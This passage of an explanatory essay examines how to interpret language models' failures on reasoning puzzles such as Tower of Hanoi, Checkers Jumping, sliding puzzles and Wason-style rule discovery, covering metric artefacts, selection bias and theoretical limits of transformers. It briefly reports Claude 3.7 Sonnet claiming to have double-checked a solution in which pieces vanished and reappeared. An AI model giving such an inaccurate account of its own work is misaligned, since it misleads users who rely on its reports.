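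Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out chance errors by setting DeepSeek-R1's *temperature* to zero, which makes the model always output its most probable next token. The model then solved none of the eight-disk towers, compared with 18.2 percent under normal sampling. This excludes random token choice as the main cause, but noise of the kind Raju and Netrapalli describe occurs inside the model's calculations and would remain at temperature zero.

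A more direct test is to restart the model from the correct position at every move. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) did this and included the best strategy in the prompt. On Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate stayed at or below 8 percent on every move. On Checkers Jumping, most moves had almost no errors, but a few went wrong more than half the time. This happened to o4-mini with 12 or more checkers per side and to GPT-5.2 with 15.

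Majority voting helps distinguish scattered slips from a consistent mistake, because it removes the slips but makes the consistent mistake more frequent. Suppose a model answers each step nine times, the answers are independent, and the majority decides. An error rate of 8 percent per answer drops to about 0.03 percent. But on a step where each answer is wrong in the same way 60 percent of the time, the majority is wrong 73 percent of the time. Pushkin and Abbé found that voting worked well on Tower of Hanoi but couldn't get models past the hard steps in Checkers Jumping.

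So at least some of the Checkers Jumping failures weren't slips. They weren't fixed gaps in ability either, because both models did better on the hardest steps when they had to write out the next eight moves instead of one. The hard steps differed between the models, so they seem to reflect each model's quirks more than the puzzle's difficulty. Both models ran at low reasoning effort, which may have made these failures more common.

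### Which parts of the claim survive

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the two most disputed puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro and partly defended the Apple study. They had Gemini solve Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, continuing from where it had stopped. It still failed at around eight disks, so they conclude that the failure reflects limits in the model's reasoning, not only output limits.

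The first half of that conclusion holds, but the second doesn't follow. Though splitting the task shortens each answer, all 255 moves still have to be right, so a slip would ruin the solution as before. Each setting also had only ten trials, and even ten failures out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 26 percent.

In another version, two copies of Gemini took turns, and they had trouble from four disks onwards. They often made legal moves back and forth without getting closer to a solution, which is some evidence of a planning problem rather than a slip. But each copy had to work out where the disks were from its partner's latest moves, which may have caused the trouble.

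On River Crossing, Gemini solved puzzles with 100 pairs when the boat had four seats. A boat that size lets one pair ferry the others across one pair at a time, so the solution takes 197 crossings but only one idea. Gemini had much more trouble with four or five pairs and a three-seat boat. The number of pairs is therefore a poor way to order the levels, and Lawsen objects for the same reason to grading any of these puzzles by their number of moves.

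The finding that accuracy collapsed still holds for the models of early 2025. They failed to write out long solutions even when they were well short of their token limits, and giving them the Tower of Hanoi algorithm didn't help. The claim that an algorithm doesn't help is weaker for Checkers Jumping, because the pseudocode for that puzzle tries possible moves and backs out of dead ends, so the models still had to search for the solution.

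Accumulated errors could explain much of the Tower of Hanoi result, and the River Crossing failures may partly come from a misread rule, so the study doesn't show that these models can't reason in general. It also doesn't show that the models perform worse than people, because it tested no people. GPT-5.2 seems to be the newest model with published results on these puzzles, and no one seems to have repeated the full study with the leading models of late 2026.

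### Sudden changes made by the metric

Scoring answers only as right or wrong can make a gradual change look sudden. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues this about *emergent abilities*, which seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. Quanta Magazine explains that the number of completely correct answers to addition problems had seemed to jump, but larger models got more and more of the digits right.

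The same thing can happen in reverse along a graded series. Suppose every answer has five digits, and mistakes in different digits are independent:

| Level | Digits right | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 77% |
| 2 | 90% | 59% |
| 3 | 80% | 33% |
| 4 | 70% | 17% |

The model loses 25 points on digits and 60 on whole answers. If people got 95 percent of digits right at every level, the model would fall short of them by the same amounts at level four. The model and people would still rank in the same order at every level on both measures, so this change of metric alters the size of a shortfall more readily than the crossing point.

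A pass mark has an even stronger effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that if a test reports only whether a score passes a threshold, the reported result jumps from 0 to 1 even when the score itself rises smoothly with model size.

The metric doesn't explain every sudden change. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two multiple-choice tests by the probability models assigned to the correct option. Performance still stayed flat until a certain point in training, then began to rise. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds jumps that remain under smoother metrics, for example in modular arithmetic.

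Researchers can publish both kinds of score, since they come from the same answers. For a puzzle like Tower of Hanoi, they need to score each move from a correct position, because otherwise one early mistake can make every later move count as wrong.

### Performance, competence and capability

The distinction between performance and competence, which Firestone applied to machines, goes back to Noam Chomsky's 1965 work on language. Performance can overstate or understate competence, as Millière and Rathkopf illustrate with two students. One cheats and passes without knowing the subject, while the other knows it well but fails because of anxiety. Millière and Rathkopf observe that researchers who study language models often use the distinction to discount a success but rarely to excuse a failure.

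We usually have to infer people's competence from their behaviour, but a language model also assigns a probability to every possible text. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests treating these probabilities as the model's competence and its answers to prompts as its performance. The earlier example of "every child has studied" fits this view. This approach works for short sentences when the model's probabilities are available, but would be hard to apply to a plan with a thousand moves.

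In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) define capability without referring to knowledge. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task when it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they don't assume that models are agents. On this account, a model that shortens its answer to save space wasn't "trying" to produce the full list, so its failure is weak evidence about whether it could.

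Testing a capability requires specific questions and a standard for success. To test whether someone can spot forged Ming vases, we could show them some vases and check their verdicts. Results on vases from another dynasty would matter only if those vases were similar enough to Ming ones. Likewise, asking a model to list 1,023 moves tests whether it can carry out a long procedure, but may be a poor test of whether it can find one. Asking it to write a program tests a third ability.

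Harding and Sharadin also treat a language model as the function that turns a list of tokens into scores for the next token, and count the prompt, the sampling method and any added software as background conditions. A claim about what a model can do should therefore state these conditions, such as whether the model could run code, which helped GPT-4 a lot on letter strings.

On the opposing view, a model that often fails at a task lacks the ability, whatever the cause. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as within a model's capability only if the model's chance of success is above a set threshold, which excludes lucky guesses. Shojaee and colleagues similarly ask how anyone can trust a model to write complex code or coordinate tools if it can't reliably carry out a sequence of steps.

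This is right about the task as a whole. A solver that completes 36 percent of ten-disk towers can't be relied on to solve them, and Harding and Sharadin's definition also requires reliable success. But the same solver makes 99.9 percent of its moves correctly and completes 97 percent of five-disk towers, so it would be odd to say it doesn't understand the rules. Its failures at ten disks show that it lacks one ability, carrying out long procedures without error.

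The cause also matters for fixing the failure. If a program can check each finished answer and attempts are independent, a solver that succeeds on 36 percent of attempts has about a 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten. More attempts would not help a solver that uses the wrong method.

### From observation to conclusion

| Observation | Next test | Conclusion allowed |
|---|---|---|
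| Every solver fails an item | Prove that a solution exists | If none exists, drop the item and draw no conclusion about the solvers |
| The model calls a legal position illegal | Explain the rule in other words and repeat the check | If the score recovers, the model had misread the rule |
| Answers are incomplete | Raise the limit, then ask for the rest in parts | If every move so far was correct and the rest follows, the limit or an early stop caused the failure |
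| Accuracy falls steeply as tasks get longer | Restart from a correct position at every step | If errors are rare and scattered, slips could explain the fall |
| The same step goes wrong in most runs | Have the model work several steps ahead | If the error remains, the model has a consistent fault at that step under these conditions |
| The program is right but the moves are wrong | Change a rule and ask for a new program | If the new program works, the model can adapt the method but not carry it out reliably |
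| The score drops suddenly at one level | Score the parts of each answer | If the parts decline gradually, the metric created the sudden drop |
| The score rises once the prompt supplies a fact or method | Test new items that need the same fact or method | If the gain carries over, knowledge was missing |
| The score leaps with new settings or after brief training | Test new items with the same settings or the trained model | If the gain carries over, the first test had understated what the model could do |
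| No test closes the gap, and people do well on the same items | Repeat with fresh items written by another team | If the gap remains, this model probably lacks the understanding that those levels require, under the conditions tested |

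## When a shortfall supports a claim of a lasting limit

A shortfall that remains after all the checks in the previous section is still a result for one model tested under particular conditions. People often draw much broader conclusions from such results, so it helps to separate three claims.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This model fails here | Repeated failure on fresh items at this level, with a human comparison and the best known prompts, tools and settings |
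| Models of this kind fail here | The same result for several models from different developers, with the kind defined before testing |
| This method of training can't get past here | Failure that persists as models grow and developers train on easier levels, or a proof whose assumptions hold for real systems |

Puzzles about rearranging blocks show how much these claims can differ. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam et al., 2024) tested models on 600 problems with three to five blocks, and on the same 600 problems in disguised wording. The best ordinary language model solved 62.6 percent of the plain problems. According to *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024), no earlier model had solved more than 4.3 percent of the disguised ones. The second claim was therefore well supported. OpenAI's o1-preview then solved 97.8 percent of the plain problems and 52.8 percent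 of the disguised ones.

Whether o1-preview refuted the third claim depends on what counts as the method. OpenAI had trained it to reason at length before answering, and it used much more computation per problem. Critics who had said that larger models and more text wouldn't be enough could still be right, but not those who had said that language models would never solve the disguised puzzles. Anyone making a claim about a training method therefore has to specify which changes would make it a new method.

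### The case for a deep limit

Kaj Sotala (2025), in *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, argues from failures that are unexpected given what else the models can do. One failure is on a sliding puzzle with six named pieces and three empty squares. A piece can move up, down or sideways into an empty square, and the task is to reach the target arrangement in as few moves as possible.

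| Row | Start | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Sun, Leaf, empty | Snake, Star, Flower |
| Middle | Bell, Snake, Star | empty, Sun, empty |
| Bottom | empty, Flower, empty | Leaf, empty, Bell |

An online solver found a solution with 15 moves. No shorter one can exist, because the pieces' distances from start to target add up to 15 squares and each move covers one. GPT-4.5 gave 30 as the minimum. In Claude 3.7 Sonnet's solution, pieces vanished and reappeared, although its working included a claim to have double-checked. The other models Sotala tried all moved a piece diagonally at some point.

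Claude did much better when Sotala first asked how to solve such a puzzle in general. It named a suitable algorithm, and when he then gave it the actual puzzle, it wrote and ran a program that found the 15 moves. He saw something similar when he wrote fiction with Claude. It suggested that two federal agents with law-enforcement powers pose as health inspectors to get into a hospital, a stock plot device that made no sense because they could just show their badges.

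Sotala thinks developers could easily train any of these failures away. He worries that models have already practised on a huge number of similar tasks, and that this practice didn't carry over to tasks a schoolchild could do. If so, removing the failures he names would leave others like them. He therefore says that a future model passing all his tests would be "zero evidence" that it could become generally intelligent.

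That warning is right about the published tests, but it goes too far if it also covers new ones. A model that passed a hundred fresh tasks of the same kind, written by people who had never seen his list, would count against his view. He also says he would change his mind if generalization improved with model size at the rate it used to. After discussion with readers, he cut his estimate of the chance that reasoning models wouldn't change the picture from about 70 percent to at most 30 percent, so the post's title now greatly overstates his confidence.

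It has no human reference group either. One reader tried the sliding puzzle using only typed text, with no drawing or copying. He lost track of the pieces several times, much as the models had, before he found a 15-move solution.

The Apple puzzle study is weak support for a lasting limit because it could not distinguish failures of reasoning from accumulated slips. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, nevertheless wrote in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, that the study showed even reasoning models failing to reason reliably beyond their training distribution.

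*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* separates three questions: whether the limit is real, whether larger models would overcome it, and whether tools would. It mentions an argument by the AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken that the limit may just be unreliability, with small errors adding up over many steps. Larger models make fewer errors, so on this view they would eventually overcome the limit without any new idea.

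### Numberwang

*Numberwang* (2025) is a small follow-up experiment to that essay, by the same writer and a collaborator. It tests whether models can do a minimal version of science by discovering a hidden rule about lists of whole numbers. The team drew up 60 rules, estimated how difficult each was, and picked 10 spread evenly across those estimates. The easiest rule was that the numbers increase. In one of the hardest, each number is the first non-zero digit of the previous number divided by 17.

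Each of 11 models received three lists that fitted the rule. In each of up to 19 rounds, it could then propose five lists and learn which fitted. It gave a final answer when it was confident.

One set of examples was [3, 3, 6, 9, 9, 18], [7, 7, 14, 21] and [4, 4, 8]. The rule is that each number after the first either repeats the one before or is the sum of the two before. A natural guess from these examples is that every number is a multiple of the first. The list [5, 5, 15] refutes this guess because it fits the guess but breaks the rule.

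Four models found none of the ten rules, and five found only one. OpenAI's o1-preview found three and Claude 3.6 Sonnet found four, which brings the average to 11 percent. With so few rules, Claude's score is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent. Claude 3.6 Sonnet also judged all the answers, including its own.

In about a quarter of cases, mostly with the smaller models, the output wasn't in the required format. Otherwise the main problem was *confirmation bias*. Models kept proposing lists that fitted their current guess, despite instructions to look for lists that would refute it. When the evidence contradicted their rule, some added exceptions instead of dropping it.

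The design goes back to an experiment that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. He told people that 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule. The rule was that the numbers increase, but many assumed something narrower, such as even numbers going up by two. *Numberwang* says that only about 20 percent of Wason's subjects solved the problem. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 6 of the 29 people (21 percent) were right on their first announcement, but that people could continue after a wrong answer and 21 (72 percent) eventually found the rule.

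The 21 percent is the closer match, since the models had only one final answer. But Wason used a single rule, the easiest of the ten in *Numberwang*, with an example chosen to mislead, so we can't tell from his results whether people would have done better or worse than 11 percent on all ten. The *Numberwang* team also played four rounds against each other and found every rule in 2 to 11 turns. They call this informal, and people who design such puzzles are not typical players.

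### Limits that later models passed

The best argument against claims of deep limits is how poorly past claims have held up. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* notes that, as late as 2020, some researchers argued that no pure language model would ever correctly complete "Three plus five equals". The essay's three main examples of weakness were block puzzles, scheduling and ARC-AGI. A reader soon found that the scheduling tests were full of errors, and within four months o1-preview had done far better on the other two.

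By the time he wrote *General Reasoning in LLMs*, an overview of his series of posts, the author saw no fundamental limit in the architecture. He gave 80 percent odds that language models would come to do most cognitive tasks as well as most people, if progress continued as expected. Part of his evidence was a larger experiment in invented worlds, where a model might have to find out what happens when it "splorficates" a "zorple". He reports that models could do this research, though unreliably. A copy of the page from February 2026 still lists the full results as forthcoming, so nobody else can check them.

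This record counts against predictions that models will never do some particular task. It doesn't refute Sotala, who expects each named failure to disappear and new ones to appear. But his prediction is hard to falsify, because anyone who searches long enough will find some simple task that a given model, or a given person, fails.

A better version would hold constant the effort spent searching for failures. For example, ten puzzle writers could each spend a day writing 100 simple tasks, without access to any model. Researchers would then measure the share of tasks that most people solve but the model fails. If that share stayed the same over several generations of models, Sotala would have a strong case for a lasting limit. If it kept falling, the remaining failures would look more like ordinary weak spots.

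### Tasks kept because models fail them

People compile lists of surprising failures differently, by trying many tasks and keeping the ones that models get wrong. Sotala quotes one person with a private test that "no model has yet passed", and another with ten puzzles on which o3-mini scored three. The second person thinks most smart people would solve all ten but has never checked. A reader of *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* points out that psychologists who study human biases also look for tasks that people get wrong.

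This can distort a comparison. Suppose people solve each of 1,000 tasks 80 percent of the time. A model solves 700 of them 95 percent of the time and the other 300 45 percent of the time. Its overall score is 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 45 = 80 percent, the same as people's.

Now a test designer runs the model once and keeps only the tasks it fails. It should fail about 35 of the 700 easier tasks and 165 of the 300 harder ones, so the new test has about 200 tasks. The designer runs the same model again on this test, and later runs a slightly better one that solves easier tasks with 97 percent reliability and harder ones with 60 percent.

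| Solver | All 1,000 tasks | The 200 kept |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 80% |
| Old model, first run | 80% | 0% |
| Old model, second run | 80% | 54% |
| New model | 86% | 66% |

On the first run, the old model seems to be 80 points behind people on the tasks the designer kept, although it is level with them over all the tasks. Running it again on the kept tasks raises its score from 0 to 54 percent, because many of its failures were bad luck, an effect called *regression to the mean*. The remaining 26-point gap is real, but it exists because the designer kept mostly tasks from the group the model is worse at.

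The selection also exaggerates progress. Anyone who compares the new model's 66 percent with the original zero will see a 66-point gain, when the general improvement is only 6 points. Even compared with the second run, the gain on the kept tasks is about 12 points, twice the general one. The same tests can therefore lead sceptics to underestimate today's models and optimists to overestimate how much the next ones have improved.

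Chance can't explain a jump like o1-preview's on the disguised blocks, since earlier models failed those almost every time. But the blocks were in the essay because models did unusually badly on them, so progress there is a poor estimate of progress in general. Designers can avoid most of this problem by choosing tasks without looking at any model's answers. If they must select failures, they should measure the gap on a second run and also report scores on a random sample of the discarded tasks.

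### Local repair or general improvement?

When a later model passes a level that its predecessors failed, developers may have trained it on that kind of task, or the model may have become better at unfamiliar tasks in general. Four comparisons help tell these explanations apart.

| Comparison | After a local repair | After a general improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh series of the same design | Gain shrinks, unless training covered the whole design | Gain remains |
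| Related series that played no part in training | Little or no gain | Clear gain |
| Curves of successive model generations | Only the repaired levels rise | The whole curve moves towards harder levels |
| Training on lower levels only | Gain stops at the trained levels | Gain extends above them |

Suppose a model scores 95, 80, 50 and 20 percent on four levels. A successor that scores 95, 95, 50 and 20 has probably been fixed specifically at level two, while one that scores 98, 92, 75 and 45 has improved broadly. If there were a lasting limit, levels one and two would approach 100 percent over several generations while level four stayed near 20.

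Several recent studies use new versions of Wason's design. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaces the numbers with words because models have very likely seen the 2-4-6 problem in training. A model sees three items, such as a pocketed bat, a skimmer and a kind of tarsier, and has to find the category the tester has in mind. It might guess "vertebrates". If the answer is "animals", testing more vertebrates will always get a yes. The model can learn that its guess is too narrow only by testing something outside it, such as three insects.

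Bertolazzi and colleagues gave 100 such games to 12 models, but not to people. GPT-5.2-Chat won 75 percent of them, the best model without a reasoning mode won 41 percent, and the small reasoning model GPT-5-Nano won 12 percent. Models that tested outside their current guess more often won more often. These scores are much higher than *Numberwang*'s, but the models had 20 turns to guess and the rules were different, so the increase doesn't measure progress.

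Jhaveri and colleagues kept the numbers but used new rules, which came closer to the second comparison in the table. The models they tested guessed a rule, tested three numbers, and repeated this up to 45 times. With ordinary instructions, success ranged from 6 percent for a small model to 73 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers also tried prompts borrowed from psychology, such as asking for a test that is the opposite of the last one in some respect. These prompts raised the average for the six models with a reasoning mode from 42 to about 56 percent.

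They then trained models to behave this way without the prompts. The training also helped on the Blicket test, in which a solver works out which objects set off a machine, and made models better at correcting their own mistakes in mathematics. This is evidence that a repair can help with tasks other than the one it was made for. The gain in mathematics is more impressive, because the Blicket test is quite similar to guessing number rules.

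In two newer benchmarks, models must discover a hidden system of causes and effects instead of a hidden rule. *CausaLab* (2026) generates a new system for every episode, so remembered facts about the world can't help. In *Causal Discovery Bench*, Liu, Peng and Shen (2026) also remove real-world cues. They find four levels of difficulty, from designing one experiment to resolving conflicting evidence without help, and trace 94.5 percent of the models' mistakes to poorly designed experiments and the rest to faulty conclusions. As in the Wason games, the weak point seems to be choosing what to test.

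One reader said the importance of Sotala's post would depend on whether its observations still held in late 2025. The weakness on sliding puzzles was still there, but only under some conditions. In November 2025, *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* reported tests of four models, without tools, on the 8-puzzle, a similar sliding puzzle with eight tiles and one empty square. Even when the models received a list of legal moves at every turn and only had to pick the best, none solved a single puzzle. But GPT-5-Thinking solved most of the puzzles when its feedback included suggestions, and o3 had already solved Sotala's original puzzle by writing a search program.

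There is less evidence on the other two comparisons. In OMEGA, training on the lower levels of a common-factor problem didn't help at the next level up, but this result comes from one small model. No one seems to have published performance curves for several generations of leading models on a private series graded by novelty or required understanding. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun et al., 2026) tests for uneven generalization using natural variations of simple problems. This method could supply the fresh items for such a comparison.

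Recording forecasts before an experiment keeps people from deciding what a result means after they see it. *Numberwang* preregistered its pilot and asked readers to predict the outcome of the larger experiment. The author had also put probabilities on his earlier views. In June 2024, he gave a 10 percent chance that language models alone would reach 85 percent on ARC-AGI before systems that combined them with other programs, and in November he raised this to 20 percent. A preview of o3 passed 85 percent by the end of the year, at enormous cost. One surprise doesn't make him a bad forecaster, but readers can tell how surprising the result was only because he had stated probabilities.

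### Limits argued from theory

Some claims of a limit rest on mathematics instead of test scores. Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, networks that pass each token through a fixed number of layers. A transformer that has to answer immediately can therefore carry out only a fixed number of sequential steps, however long the problem is.

A ball is under one of five cups, and a solver has to find it after a list of swaps. The solver can follow the ball one swap at a time, or save time by combining the swaps in pairs, then the pairs in pairs, and so on, which takes about 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. The number of rounds still grows with the list, so a network with a fixed number of layers should fail once the list is long enough. Most mathematicians doubt that a cleverer shortcut exists, but they haven't proved that none does.

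Writing out intermediate steps removes this limit. If the model writes down where the ball is after each swap, each new token requires only one small step. Merrill and Sabharwal show in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that, with enough written steps, a transformer can in principle solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time. As *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* points out, such a result proves that a transformer could reason generally, but not that training on text will teach it to.

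In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri and colleagues (2023) studied tasks that combine many dependent steps, such as long multiplication and logic-grid puzzles. Models at the time did well on small problems and badly on large ones, even after training on many small ones. Dziri and colleagues suggest that the models were matching parts of a problem to pieces of working from their training data, without learning the general procedure. They also argue that errors accumulate over many steps, as in the Tower of Hanoi. The same is true of a person who never checks their work. No one seems to have repeated the whole study with models from 2026.

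The table lists what these theoretical arguments assume and what current systems can do about it.

| Assumption | What can remove it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The answer must come at once | Long written reasoning | The working must fit within the model's limits |
| A mistake is permanent | Checking and backtracking | Mistakes the model doesn't notice |
| The model does every step itself | Running code | The model must choose and write the right program |
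| The model must hold everything in its context | Files and other external memory | The model must decide what to save and when to look it up |
| Training teaches fragments, not procedures | Nothing in the first four rows | Only tests on unfamiliar tasks can settle it |

The last assumption is the one that matters for Sotala's argument. Claude could name the right algorithm for the sliding puzzle and could write and run the program, but it didn't do so until he had asked about the general method. No theorem about layers or accumulated errors predicts that failure, and longer reasoning and better tools won't help a model that doesn't recognise when to use them.
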